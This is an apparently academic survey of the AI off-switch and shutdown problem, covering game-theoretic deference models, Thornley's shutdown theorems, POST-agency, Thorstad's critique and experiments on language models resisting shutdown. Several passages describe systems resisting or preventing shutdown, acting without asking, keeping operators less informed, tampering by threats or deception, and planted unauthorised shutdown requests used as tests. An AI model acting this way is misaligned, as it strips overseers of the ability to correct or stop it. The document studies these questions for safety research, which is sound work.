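Acting at once is worth P × G + (1 − P) × B. Deferring is worth P × r₊ × G + (1 − P) × (1 − r₋) × B. (The theorem as printed has r₋ in the last term where its proof correctly has 1 − r₋.) Deferring is therefore better than acting when the harm it avoids is greater than the benefit it loses:

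(1 − P) × r₋ × |B| > P × (1 − r₊) × G.

For the hospital this becomes 4r₋ > 9(1 − r₊), so the two error rates carry different weights. Deferring to a permissive operator, who refuses only 5% of good patches but allows half of the bad ones, is worth 6.55. Deferring to a nervous operator, who refuses half of the good patches and allows only 5% of the bad ones, is worth 4.3, which is less than the 5 from acting without asking. The agent would therefore ask the permissive operator and bypass the nervous one, even though the nervous one prevents nearly all the damage. That is the right choice given the example's utilities, but a hospital that suspected −40 understated the harm of a broken network would want the agent to ask the nervous operator too.

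In their own paper on the off-switch problem, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon object that a person who minimises their own utility is a counterintuitive model of human error. This doesn't matter when there are only two options, because choosing the worse one is the same as minimising utility. A bigger problem is that multiplying the averages r₊ and G gives the right answer only if the operator's chance of error is unrelated to how good the action is. Suppose a good action is equally likely to be worth 1 or 19, and the operator refuses half of the small benefits and none of the large ones. The averages give 0.75 × 10 = 7.5, but deferring preserves 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 19 = 9.75. The noisily rational operator also makes more mistakes when the benefit is small. The five statistics are therefore enough for the hospital, where there is only one good value and one bad one, but they do not cover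 every pattern of error, although Wängberg and colleagues suggest they do.

### Learning from the operator's messages

These models start with the system's beliefs about U already in place. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, the paper by Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, includes the step in which the system forms them. In a *signalling game*, one player has private information and sends a message, and the other reads the message and then acts. Their version has four steps:

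1. Chance determines the operator's utility function and the errors the operator will make.
2. The operator sends a message, which is a list of choices between options.
3. The system updates its beliefs, then either carries out a new option, keeps the status quo, or defers.
4. If the system defers, the operator allows the new option or switches the system off.

Standard signalling games end at the third step.

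In one example, the operator compares risotto recipes that differ only in the amount of butter, preferring 6.5 units to 3.5, for instance, and the system infers how taste varies with butter. It can never recover the operator's utility function exactly, because many functions produce the same preferences, but more comparisons rule out more of them. The system must then decide whether to make a new recipe instead of the best one the operator knows.

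Benavoli and his co-authors model *bounded rationality*, meaning rational choice within the limits of a person's abilities, in two ways. In the first, a random error affects how good each option looks, and the operator picks whichever looks better. The operator has a 50% chance of picking either of two equally good options, and is very unlikely to pick the worse one when the difference in value is large. In the second, the operator has a limit of discernibility, σ. The operator always picks an option that is better by more than σ, but cannot tell the options apart when the difference is smaller, and so returns both.

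When the operator makes random errors, a system will defer only if it is uncertain about the operator's utility, and even then it may not. Benavoli and his co-authors also ran 1,000 simulations, each with a new utility function and a message of 30 noisy preferences. They compared four ways of inferring the utility, three of which kept a measure of uncertainty. The fourth kept only the single best estimate, as an ordinary neural network would, and the system using it never deferred. They conclude that designers should avoid learning methods that give no measure of uncertainty.

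The first result follows from the set-up, because a system with only one estimate treats every disagreement as the operator's mistake, even when the estimate is wrong. The other three methods are more informative, since they led to similar decisions even though some approximated the uncertainty much more crudely than others. This is encouraging for designers, who can't expect a real system to update its beliefs exactly.

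An operator could also try to mislead the system. Benavoli and his co-authors find that an operator with a limit of discernibility always does best to send an honest message, because the operator and the system want the same thing. But if a random error reverses an operator's preference on one occasion, that operator does best in a single round by sending a message that gives the system the wrong estimate. The researchers expect honesty to be the better policy over repeated rounds, but leave the proof to future work.

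### The cost of asking

Messages in the basic signalling game are free, which game theorists call *cheap talk*. Benavoli and colleagues then add a cost proportional to the length of the message. The cost of messages the operator has already sent is the same whatever the system does next, so it doesn't affect the decision. But deferring requires one more message. If that message costs c, the hospital agent's deference incentive becomes

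Δ = (9 − 13e − c) − 5 = 4 − 13e − c.

With an operator who is wrong one time in ten, the agent asks as long as the question costs less than 2.7.

The cost of messages matters most for a system that is certain of the operator's utility. If messages are free and the operator never errs, such a system does equally well by asking and by acting. Any cost makes acting better, so the system stops deferring even to this operator. Benavoli and his co-authors advise an operator who values the off switch not to penalise messages.

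That advice is easy to follow if the cost is a penalty the designer chose, but harder if the cost is real, such as waking a network engineer at three in the morning. The designer could leave the engineer's sleep out of the agent's payoff, but the agent would then ask even when the answer was worth less than the sleep.

### Options the operator cannot rank

Two options are *incomparable* if the operator prefers neither but they are not equally good. Benavoli and his co-authors first consider incomparability that arises because the operator cannot detect small differences in value. When the operator cannot tell two options apart, the payoff from deferring is a set containing both of their values, each reduced by a small penalty for the imprecision. Suppose that installing a patch is worth 2, the alternative is worth 0, the operator cannot detect differences smaller than 3, and the penalty is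 1. Deferring then yields the set {1, −1} and acting yields 2, so a system that knows all this will install the patch without asking.

A system that is unsure has to compare a set of expected payoffs for deferring with the single expected payoffs of acting and of doing nothing. Benavoli and his co-authors offer two rules. Under the cautious rule, the system defers only if the worst member of the set is at least as good as both alternatives. Under the lenient rule, only the best member has to be at least as good as both. The designer's choice of rule can therefore decide whether the system defers.

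But when an operator cannot detect a difference of 2 between two options, one of them is still slightly better. Options can be incomparable in a stronger sense when the operator has aims with no agreed way to weigh them against each other, such as patients' safety and their privacy. Benavoli and his co-authors represent this by giving the operator a separate utility function for each aim. On one of their criteria, an option beats another only if it is at least as good for every aim and better for at least one.

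Benavoli and co-authors' results for several utility functions are nearly the same as for a single one, but they acknowledge that this is because they stated them only for cases in which one option beats another. A patch that gains 10 in safety and loses 3 in privacy neither beats switching the system off nor loses to it, so the system is left undecided. They expect that several utility functions would be harder to learn than one, making the system less certain and more likely to defer, but they don't prove it. They also don't say what an undecided system should do. If its designers let it choose any option that no other option beats, it could install the patch without asking. They later turned to non-Archimedean utilities, which allow one aim to take absolute priority over another.

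### When a rational operator lacks information

The operator may also be unable to judge an action because the system has seen something the operator hasn't. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber and colleagues keep the shared payoff, the free questions and the rational operator, and change only what each side knows. Chance selects a state of the world, and the operator and the system each observe part of it. The system then acts, asks or switches itself off, as before. Garber and colleagues look for the *optimal policy pair*, the pair of strategies with the highest expected payoff.

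In their File Deletion Game, an operator wants to delete some files. The operator's computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only the operator knows which. The system has obtained some code for the job and can tell whether it is legacy code, which works on version 1.0, or modern code, which works on version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

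| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes the older version, while legacy code on the newer version merely fails to delete the files.

If the system always asks, the operator learns nothing about the code from the question. On version 1.0, running the code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so the operator refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so the operator agrees. The expected payoff is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

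Now suppose the system runs legacy code at once and asks only about modern code. An operator who is asked can infer that the code is modern, and so refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. The expected payoff is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4, which is higher than for any other pair of strategies. The improvement comes entirely from running legacy code on version 1.0, which is worth 3 but which a rational operator who cannot see the code would refuse.

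This doesn't contradict Theorem 1, which assumes that the operator knows what the action is worth. Here the operator makes the best decision possible with half the relevant facts, and the system has the other half.

It is also debatable whether the system is resisting its operator. An optimal policy pair is much like an agreement made in advance, and a sensible operator would happily tell the system to run legacy code without asking. But the model treats acting with permission and disabling the switch as the same move. In practice they differ a good deal, because an operator who has given permission can withdraw it while the switch still works. Garber and colleagues also warn that the payoffs may leave out some of what the operator cares about, so the strategy with the highest payoff may not be the one the operator would want.

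### More information can reduce deference

Garber and colleagues prove that if the system's observations add nothing to what the operator already knows, there is an optimal policy pair in which the system always defers to the operator. If the operator's observations add nothing to what the system knows, there is an optimal policy pair in which the system never defers. In both of these extreme cases, the better informed side can make the decision even if it doesn't know the full state of the world.

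One might therefore expect that giving the operator more information, or the system less, would lead to more deference. Garber and colleagues show that both can have the opposite effect. In a variant of the File Deletion Game there are three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely types of code, with these payoffs for running the code:

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
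| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the operator sees only the first digit of the version number, the best strategy is to refuse on version 1 and agree on version 2. The system asks about both types of code, and the expected payoff is (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

If the operator sees the full version number, agreeing on version 1.1 as well becomes worthwhile, because code B can then run there. But the operator gives the same answer for code A, which does damage on version 1.1. Over the three versions, asking about code A now yields 0 − 2 + 3 = 1, while running it at once yields 1 − 2 + 3 = 2. The system therefore stops asking about code A and continues to ask about code B. The expected payoff rises to (2 + 6)/6 = 4/3, so the better-informed operator is better off even though the system defers less.

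In another example, an assistant fixes bugs for a programmer who may be a novice or an expert. The programmer knows which, and the assistant can see whether there are few, some or many bugs. The assistant does best to ask the programmer first when there are few or some bugs, and to start work at once when there are many. If it can no longer distinguish some from many, it does best to ask only when there are few. Having less information therefore makes the assistant ask less often, and the expected payoff falls from 11/6 to 5/3.

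In both examples, the information changes which sets of situations the two sides can identify as ones to act in. Using the best available set may require the system to ask more or less often. Better information never lowers the payoff of the optimal policy pair, but it has no consistent effect on deference. Garber and colleagues leave open how often real situations resemble their examples.

### More communication can reduce it too

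In the File Deletion Game, the operator can infer from the system's question that the code is modern. Garber and colleagues let the system communicate this directly by adding one round of free messages before anyone acts. If the system can report which type of code it has, the operator can allow exactly the two good combinations, for an expected payoff of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. The system can then always defer, and the payoff is higher than the 7/4 it achieved by sometimes acting alone.

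This holds whenever the system can communicate everything it has observed. Similarly, if the operator can tell the system everything the operator has observed, there is an optimal policy pair in which the system never defers. For example, giving the system the computer's version number also yields 2, with the system making every decision.

When the system can communicate only part of what it knows, the effect is harder to predict. More available messages never lower the best achievable payoff, but Garber and colleagues prove that they can reduce deference. In their proof the system has three possible observations. In two of them, the operator needs to know exactly which one the system has made in order to choose well, while in the third, acting is usually reasonable. If the system can send no messages, it does best to ask every time, and the operator agrees only when the action is good under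 all three observations. If it has two messages, it uses them to distinguish the two difficult observations and acts alone on the third. The third can be as common as one likes, so two messages instead of none can take the system from always asking to hardly ever asking. With three messages it always asks again. (The payoffs printed in the proof leave this policy tied with one that always asks, but slightly raising one of them breaks the tie.)

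Restricting what the operator can say may also backfire. In another of their games, the operator can send the system one of two messages. The system then asks in some situations where it would have switched itself off without the message.

A hospital should have the agent send its full findings with each request, if the operator has time to read them. A short alert with a fixed menu of warnings gives the hospital better results than no information, but it may give the agent a reason to ask less often.

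### Questions that the operator misreads

The optimal policy pairs rely on the operator drawing the right conclusion from being asked. People may not do this. Garber and colleagues cite experiments in which people who could not coordinate beforehand reasoned only one or two steps about what others would do. They also analyse an operator who ignores the system's choice and decides only from their own observations. Finding an optimal policy pair is also NP-hard, so even a careful operator might not find one in a large game.

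With this operator, the system can still ask less when the operator is better informed or the system is worse informed. Giving the operator more information can now also lower the payoff. In one game, an operator with detailed information agrees in only one of three situations, and the expected payoff is 1/3. With coarser information, the same operator agrees in two of them, the system switches itself off when it detects that the action would do net harm, and the expected payoff is 1/2. A system acting only for the operator's good could therefore have a reason to keep the operator less informed. This would matter even more if the system were arguing for its own survival.

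*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) combines this kind of operator with a cost of asking. It builds on *The Oversight Game* (2025), in which the system chooses whether to act or ask and the operator simultaneously chooses whether to trust or oversee it. The operator can intervene only if the system asks and the operator oversees. Tong gives each side private information. The operator knows how much each outcome matters, and the system knows how good its proposal is.

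In Tong's example, a warehouse robot proposes to take an item quickly from a high shelf. If the shelf is sound, this is worth 430 on average to the operator. If a bracket is damaged, it is worth −840, because the stack will probably topple. The robot's sensors show that the bracket is damaged. The operator cannot see this and puts the chance of damage at 0.3, so the proposal appears to be worth

0.7 × 430 + 0.3 × (−840) = 49.

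Since 49 is positive, the operator would trust the robot even if it asked. Asking costs 100 and would change nothing, so the robot doesn't ask and goes ahead with the dangerous grasp.

The outcome changes if both sides understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, because the operator then treats the question as a warning and stops the robot. The robot doesn't know the operator's priorities and assigns a probability of 0.5 that the operator would want to stop it. Even so, this arrangement is worth 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 more on average than never asking. If the robot asked before every grasp, the operator would have no reason to think this grasp was dangerous, unless the robot also reported the bracket.

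The failure depends partly on the robot having only two moves. In the off-switch game, it could also switch itself off. A robot that knew about the bracket would have good reason to do so, unless it thought the operator might value the item enough to accept the danger.

Tong also partially analyzes repeated rounds, in which the operator can learn from the results, since a stack never topples from a sound shelf in the example, or from the fact that the robot asked. Even a question that the operator ignores in one round can raise their estimate of the danger and lead them to intervene in the next. By then the robot has already carried out the first grasp, so neither way of learning prevents an accident in the first round.

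## Systems with preferences about their own shutdown

In the off-switch game, the system has no objective except the operator's. Developers may instead end up with a system that pursues a goal of its own. *The shutdown problem* (2024), by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, is about systems of this kind that know people could shut them down and are able to interfere.

Nate Soares and colleagues posed the shutdown problem in *Corrigibility* (2015). According to David Thorstad's summary in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), they wanted a system that tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, doesn't manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair broken safety measures such as a shutdown button, and preserves their ability to correct it as it changes. Thornley works with a narrower version, in which the system must shut down when someone presses the shutdown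 button, must not try to prevent or cause the press, and must otherwise pursue its goals competently. Without the last requirement the problem would be trivial, since a system that does nothing meets the first two. The requirement also matters in practice, because if all reliable systems are useless, developers may choose to build useful ones that don't shut down reliably.

### From a preference to interference

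Thornley's first theorem concerns what he calls a *shutdown-influencing state*, in which the system has three options. If it leaves the shutdown button alone, it expects a press with probability g. Trying to prevent a press lowers that probability to f, and trying to cause one raises it to h. The three actions change nothing else, so the system gives up nothing by trying to influence the button.

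Suppose the hospital's maintenance agent cares only about how many patches it installs. If it stays on tonight it will install ten more, and if the operator presses the button it will install none. Let g be 0.5, f be 0.2 and h be 0.9. The agent then expects 0.5 × 10 = 5 patches from leaving the button alone, 0.8 × 10 = 8 from trying to prevent a press, and 0.1 × 10 = 1 from trying to cause one. For any system that maximises expected utility, preventing beats leaving by

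(g − f) × (U − P),

where U is the value of the outcome in which the button stays unpressed and P the value of the outcome in which someone presses it. (U here is no longer the value of an action to the operator.) Since g is larger than f, the sign depends only on which outcome the system prefers.

The theorem itself doesn't need numerical utilities. It needs six weaker conditions:

| Condition | What it requires of the system |
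|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is available |
| Backward Induction | It predicts what it will do or get at the next step, and evaluates its present actions accordingly |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | It doesn't care, for its own sake, whether it tried to influence the button |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Moving probability between two prospects it is indifferent between makes no difference to it |
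| Transitivity | If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z |
| Better Chances | It prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y otherwise, to a lower one |

The proof then runs as follows:

1. The outcome after a press is the same whichever action came before it, except for the fact that the system took that action. The system doesn't care about that fact, so it is indifferent between the three versions of the pressed outcome, and likewise between the three versions of the unpressed one.
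2. If the system prefers the unpressed outcome to the pressed one after any one of the actions, transitivity extends this preference to the other two.
3. By Better Chances, the system therefore prefers a press with probability f to a press with probability g or h.
4. By Backward Induction, the system treats its three actions as exactly these gambles, so it prefers trying to prevent the press to both alternatives.
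5. A system never chooses an action when it prefers another available one, so it tries to prevent the press. If it prefers the pressed outcome, the same steps lead it to try to cause one.

Thornley assumes only that the system acts as if it had beliefs and preferences, so "prefers" here describes its behaviour. The second half of the theorem applies to real designs. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes a 2016 model in which every state has a negative reward except shutdown, which has a reward of zero. The best policy in that model is to shut down immediately, which is fairly safe but not very useful.

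A system with no preference between the two outcomes would have no such reason to interfere. Thornley's second theorem shows that this is hard to arrange if the system's preferences are transitive and *complete*, meaning that for any two prospects it either prefers one or is indifferent between them. He imagines a system that discovers between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one, and always prefers more facts when the length is the same. If it is indifferent between three facts in a short run and three in a long run, it must prefer four in a long run to three in a short one. It can be indifferent in at most 6 of the 36 possible pairings of a short run with a long one. A system that is better at distinguishing good work from bad will therefore more often have a preference about whether the button is pressed.

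Tampering normally takes time and resources, which the first theorem leaves out. The third theorem shows that this may not be enough to discourage it. Suppose the fact-finding system is modestly patient and would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first. Suppose also that after finding 50 facts, it doesn't care whether it shuts down at once or first spends a step finding nothing. By transitivity, it prefers finding nothing now and 101 facts later to finding 50 facts and then shutting down. It would therefore give up all 50 facts to stop the shutdown, and a more patient system would give up more. But a system willing to make this sacrifice still needs a way to stop the shutdown. Operators might be able to ensure that tampering always loses the system more than it gains, and Thornley regards whether they can do so as the key question for designs that rely on impatience.

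An obvious remedy is to train the system to dislike tampering, which would violate the third condition. Thornley doubts this would work, for two reasons. First, trainers can penalise a system for blocking access to the button, but it may learn to avoid only the methods they penalised. It could still prevent a press with misleading arguments, threats, a decoy button or another system's help. Second, the aversion might be strong enough to prevent tampering during training but too weak to do so when the system finds an unusually good opportunity. Nobody can yet inspect a system well enough to rule out either failure.

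### Utility indifference

In 2015, Stuart Armstrong proposed a second remedy, which adds a correcting term to the system's utility so that it is always indifferent to whether the button is pressed. In the hospital example, the term would add 10 to the utility of the outcome in which the button is pressed. Leaving the button alone, preventing a press and causing one are then all worth 10, so if the act of tampering reduces the system's utility even slightly, the system does best to leave the button alone.

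The term has to match what the system could have achieved by staying on. If the designers set it at 9, the agent prefers to stay on, and if they set it at 11, it prefers shutdown. Carey's reward for shutting down was just as sensitive to small differences. Thornley classifies these systems as violating Option Set Independence and thinks the approach has some promise, but notes that Soares and colleagues found several ways such systems fail to be shutdownable. One weakness is that an agent that gains nothing by preventing a press also gains nothing by keeping the button working. If a cable comes loose and reconnecting it would take time away from patching, the agent leaves it loose, and so fails the requirement to repair safety measures.

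### Lives of different length

The second theorem assumes complete preferences, which Thornley's own proposal drops. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training systems to have "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", or POST. A trajectory is everything the system does and encounters, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. A POST-agent may prefer a ten-step run with more patches to one with fewer, but it has no preference between any ten-step run and any eleven-step run. These runs are incomparable for it, so adding a patch to one need not create a preference, as it would if the agent were indifferent between them.

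Thornley argues that a competent system never faces a choice between definite lengths. Whatever it does, it gives some probability to each possible length, because a system that updates by conditionalisation can never raise a probability that it has set to zero. Allowing shutdown and resisting it are therefore gambles over the same set of lengths, with different probabilities. Thornley offers this as a reply to the objection that a POST-agent would resist shutdown at random, because a system with no preference between two options chooses between them at random.

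Thornley argues that a competent system won't give anything up to shift probability between outcomes when it has no preference between them. In the same way, you wouldn't bribe an ice-cream server to bias a wheel that picks your flavour if you had no preference between the flavours. Combined with a version of POST for gambles, this principle gives *Neutrality*: the system never gives anything up to shift probability between lives of different length.

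His example is a system that cares only about paperclips. Resisting shutdown costs it one paperclip at the first step but makes a second step much more likely:

| | Total if it works for one step | Total if it works for two steps | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

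A system that maximised the average would resist. A neutral system compares the options separately for each length. Allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip in both columns, so the system allows it. This holds even if the system has bad values, as long as resisting would leave it with less of what it values at each length. Thornley thinks this is almost always true, since resources used to resist can't also be used to make paperclips.

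Thornley also discusses exceptions, such as a paperclip-maker that might build its factory on top of the shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. If there are several separate ways to stop the system, it is unlikely to block all of them by accident. A neutral system might also create other systems that aren't neutral, but he expects it to copy itself instead, because copying is easy and the copies would be neutral too.

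The more troublesome exception arises when surviving would be evidence of the system's power. Suppose a system that resists and survives would conclude that it can make 10 paperclips in the second step instead of 2. Resisting is then worse in the first column and better in the second, so Neutrality no longer determines whether the system prefers to resist. Thornley replies that surviving with hardly any effort would be even stronger evidence of power, so the system would put very little effort into resisting. In his example, this raises its chance of a second step only from 0.1 to 0.1001. That is reassuring if power and effort are related in this way, but it is a prediction about the system's beliefs that the proof doesn't guarantee.

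Neutrality also doesn't determine whether a system should invest. In another example, a system can add $1 to a user's bank balance now, or nothing now and $3 at the next step if it is still running. Thornley therefore derives a stronger condition, *Neutrality+*, under which the system adds up the utility it expects at each possible length and ignores how likely each length is. If a dollar counts the same at both lengths, taking the money now scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the system invests.

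A drawback of the same rule is that the system would invest even if shutdown after the first step were 99% certain. Investing would then yield only 0.01 × 3 = $0.03 on average, against $1 for taking the money. Designers can train the system to give long lives less weight, but they have to fix the weight beforehand, so it won't change if the system learns that shutdown is near.

Philosophers also worry that incomplete preferences expose a system to a *money pump*, a series of choices that each seem acceptable but together leave it worse off. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a post on the Alignment Forum, offers a choice rule that prevents money pumps in which the system's own preferences force it into the loss. A commenter on the post objects that such a system might still settle on a plan in which nobody presses the button, and then actively keep operators from changing it. Neutrality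 rules out this plan as long as defending it leaves the system worse off at one length and no better off at any other.

### A command that outranks every task

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) keep a definite ranking of shutting down and staying on, but make it depend on the operator's command. The system should prefer shutting down if the operator orders it to, and staying on otherwise. They prove that when preferences about shutdown are independent of preferences about tasks, a system can meet both requirements for every task only if its utility for shutdown depends on the command in this way.

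The simplest version gives the system a bonus for doing as the operator says. If the bonus is 20, the hospital's agent will accept shutdown when evading it would let the agent install one patch worth 10, but not when it would let the agent install three, worth 30 in total. Enough tasks will outweigh any finite bonus. With an infinite bonus, the agent could no longer tell a good patch from a bad one, because infinity plus 10 equals infinity minus 40.

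Ordinary utilities are *Archimedean*, meaning that enough small gains always add up to more than any single large one. Benavoli and colleagues drop this property and give each option two numbers, the first for compliance and the second for the task. The system chooses the option with the higher first number and uses the second only to break ties. It therefore prefers complying with a task value of −40 to disobeying with a task value of a million, and among the ways of complying, it chooses the most useful one.

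They would build in the top level by hand because it is hard to learn from examples. If the training data don't record whether the operator wanted a shutdown, the system learns whichever choice the operator made more often and may then always try to bring about that outcome.

A system that gives shutdown absolute priority cannot make the exceptions Russell raised at TED, so a car would stop even if a five-year-old told it to. Benavoli and colleagues answer that the surroundings have to make stopping safe, as a qualified pilot does by taking over when an autopilot switches off. They acknowledge that strict priority works badly for vaguer rules under uncertainty, since a system that may never risk killing anyone could not drive at all. But they think "shut down when told" is clear enough to avoid most of this difficulty.

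A bigger gap is that their model takes the command as given. A system gets the full compliance score both when it obeys an order to stop and when it carries on because nobody gave one. If shutdown would mean completing fewer tasks, the second number is higher when the order never comes, so the system prefers that outcome. The ranking by itself therefore doesn't ensure Thornley's second requirement, that the system not try to prevent the button from being pressed.

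### Thorstad's appeal to conditional preferences

Thorstad doubts that anyone has shown that these remedies address a real problem. He is concerned with how the shutdown problem is used in arguments for existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. He therefore considers only cases where the system's actions would lead to such a catastrophe, and asks whether it is hard to build a competent system that, in those cases, would stop when asked and wouldn't try to prevent the request.

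Thorstad's main objection to the first theorem is that it describes what the system prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. When his dog picks up something disgusting on a walk, the dog prefers to eat it until he says to drop it, and then prefers to drop it. He argues that a shutdown request can likewise change a system's preferences in two ways. The request is evidence that carrying on may be disastrous, and a system that cares about respecting people's wishes will no longer be indifferent to whether it interfered with the button.

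An urgent shutdown request could greatly change a system's preference by raising its estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Suppose a system values staying on at 10 and a catastrophe at −1,000. If it puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, staying on is worth about 9. If an urgent request raises its estimate to 5%, staying on is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −40.5, and it prefers to stop.

Both effects depend on the system having the right goals. A system that counts only patches treats the operator's alarm as evidence about patches. Carey's faulty system had a sign error and treated every shutdown command as a mistake. Thorstad accepts that systems won't always do what people want, but he thinks that is very different from causing a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

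A conditional preference also does not cover how the system behaves before the request. A dog that reliably drops food on command may still learn to pick it up out of sight. Similarly, a system that would obey a shutdown request, but would prefer not to receive one, has a reason to hide whatever would prompt it. Thorstad's definition of the problem rules out such concealment, so his reply works only if the system respects what the operator would ask if fully informed, as well as what the operator does ask.

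Thornley's doubts about trained aversions apply here too, because respect for requests might be as patchy or weak as a dislike of tampering. Thorstad responds that designers need to train this specific aversion only if the system is already disposed to cause catastrophes and ignore requests to stop. Much of the disagreement is about the burden of proof. Thornley wants grounds for confidence that a system will not interfere, which nobody has, while Thorstad wants grounds for thinking that it probably will interfere in the cases that matter most, and finds none. An operator deciding whether to deploy a system on a hospital network has good reason to want the assurance Thornley asks for, since a broken infusion pump is serious enough to justify it even without any threat to humanity.

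### The premises behind the catastrophe argument

Thorstad finds similar gaps in the coffee argument, which he calls the argument from instrumental convergence. Even if staying on helps with most goals considered individually, a system may have many goals, and some, such as respect for human wishes, may favour shutdown. The argument therefore needs premises about which goals the system has and how it weighs them. It needs even stronger premises to support conclusions about catastrophe, because a catastrophe would set back many goals.

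Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar try to supply such premises in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They consider a trained system in a new situation where it can shut down or move to a state that it can revisit. If its learned rewards make shutdown the best choice, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for the other state produces a set of rewards that doesn't, provided the system cares enough about the future. This is because the system can collect the larger reward repeatedly by returning to that state. Each additional state of this kind allows another swap, so every set of rewards that favours shutdown corresponds to more sets that don't. If training is equally likely to produce any of these sets, shutdown becomes improbable as the number of such states grows.

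Thorstad rejects this last assumption. A person who has learned not to steal will probably not steal an unattended albino snake, even if they have never seen one before, and adding more bad options doesn't make them much less likely to walk away. He argues that current AI systems also learn general features of situations and apply them to new ones. He seems right to reject the assumption of equal probability. But what a system learns about shutdown in training may still not carry over to a situation very different from any it met there, which is a weaker worry and closer to Thornley's.

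### The cost of neutrality

Thorstad also argues that the remedies carry a *safety tax*, a loss of performance in exchange for safety. His example is an experiment by Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026), who trained systems to behave like POST-agents in small grid worlds. The system moves around collecting coins and can press a button that makes the game longer. The researchers measured neutrality as

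−Σ Pr(l) × log₂ Pr(l),

where Pr(l) is the probability that the system's behaviour leads to a game of length l. With two possible lengths, this is 1 for a system that brings about each half the time and 0 for one that always picks the same length. They measured usefulness by comparing the coins collected with the most that anyone could collect in a game of that length.

The trained systems scored nearly the maximum on both. Thorstad objects that a system can be perfectly "useful" in this sense and still waste most of its opportunities. If the short game offers 1 coin and the long one 100, a neutral system collects 50.5 on average, while an ordinary one extends the game and collects 100. The loss grows without limit as the long game offers more coins, although with two lengths it never exceeds half of the available coins.

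He compares the neutral system to someone who reasons that he will be richer if he doesn't pay his taxes, whether or not he goes to jail. The reasoning fails because not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley had already answered a similar comparison in a note. A person who pays to protect a car prefers paying and keeping the windscreen to saving the money and losing the windscreen. A POST-agent has no preference between running for a long time and running for a short time, so it makes no mistake by its own preferences.

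This defends the system's rationality but not its value to the operator, who may well prefer a longer run. A better defence is that the operator can usually extend the run. Thornley's neutral systems don't spend resources to bring about shutdown either, and outside the grid world he expects them to choose between gambles rather than pick run lengths at random. The disadvantage to the operator arises mainly when a system has to act to keep itself running, for instance by renewing a server session that expires at midnight. A neutral system wouldn't spend resources on that merely to gain time, so the hospital would have to arrange the renewal itself.

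### Unfinished tasks and unclear instructions

The most prominent experiment in this debate is reported in *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026). As Thorstad describes it, they gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems and a command for requesting each new one. Partway through, they told each model that its next request would trigger a script to shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

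When the researchers added an instruction to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when they specified that shutdown came before the current task, but fell to 2% when they told it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction. According to Benavoli and colleagues, most models resisted more when the instruction was in the system prompt, where developers put a model's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message.

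Thorstad doesn't find the first result surprising, since the models had a task to finish and no reason to think shutdown would do more than interrupt it. He adds that the experiment covered only one harmless task, and that one model accounted for most of the resistance remaining after an explicit instruction.

In *Self-preservation or instruction ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tested whether models resisted shutdown because the instructions were unclear. By Thorstad's account, they kept the strengthened instruction and also told three leading models that complying meant carrying on and requesting the next task. Resistance disappeared entirely. It also disappeared when they told the models that the reason for the shutdown was that a more capable system would replace them and they would be wiped. A model trying to preserve itself should have resisted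 more. This counts heavily against self-preservation as the explanation in this experiment, though results from three models on one kind of task can't settle the question for other models or tasks.

### Shutdown requests with a signature

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, 2026) deals with some of these limitations. It inserts a shutdown request into the record of a task already under way and tests how a model responds. The records came from 50 tasks or sessions from each of three sources: SWE-bench Verified (software bugs to fix), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (real conversations between developers and coding agents). Testing seven models with six wordings of the request at ten positions in each record made 63,000 trials.

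The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first ask for a check of the request's digital signature to find out whether the request came from the trusted operator. Postponing, refusing and carrying on with the task counted as non-compliance. The overall non-compliance rate was 0.8% on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat.

Biyani and colleagues had earlier run the same requests on the two benchmarks without signatures. They had also hidden 32 unauthorised requests per model in files and query results that the model read during Terminal-Bench tasks, where the right response is to carry on. The Terminal-Bench results were:

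| Model | Non-compliance with signature check | Non-compliance without it | Stops on unauthorised requests, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
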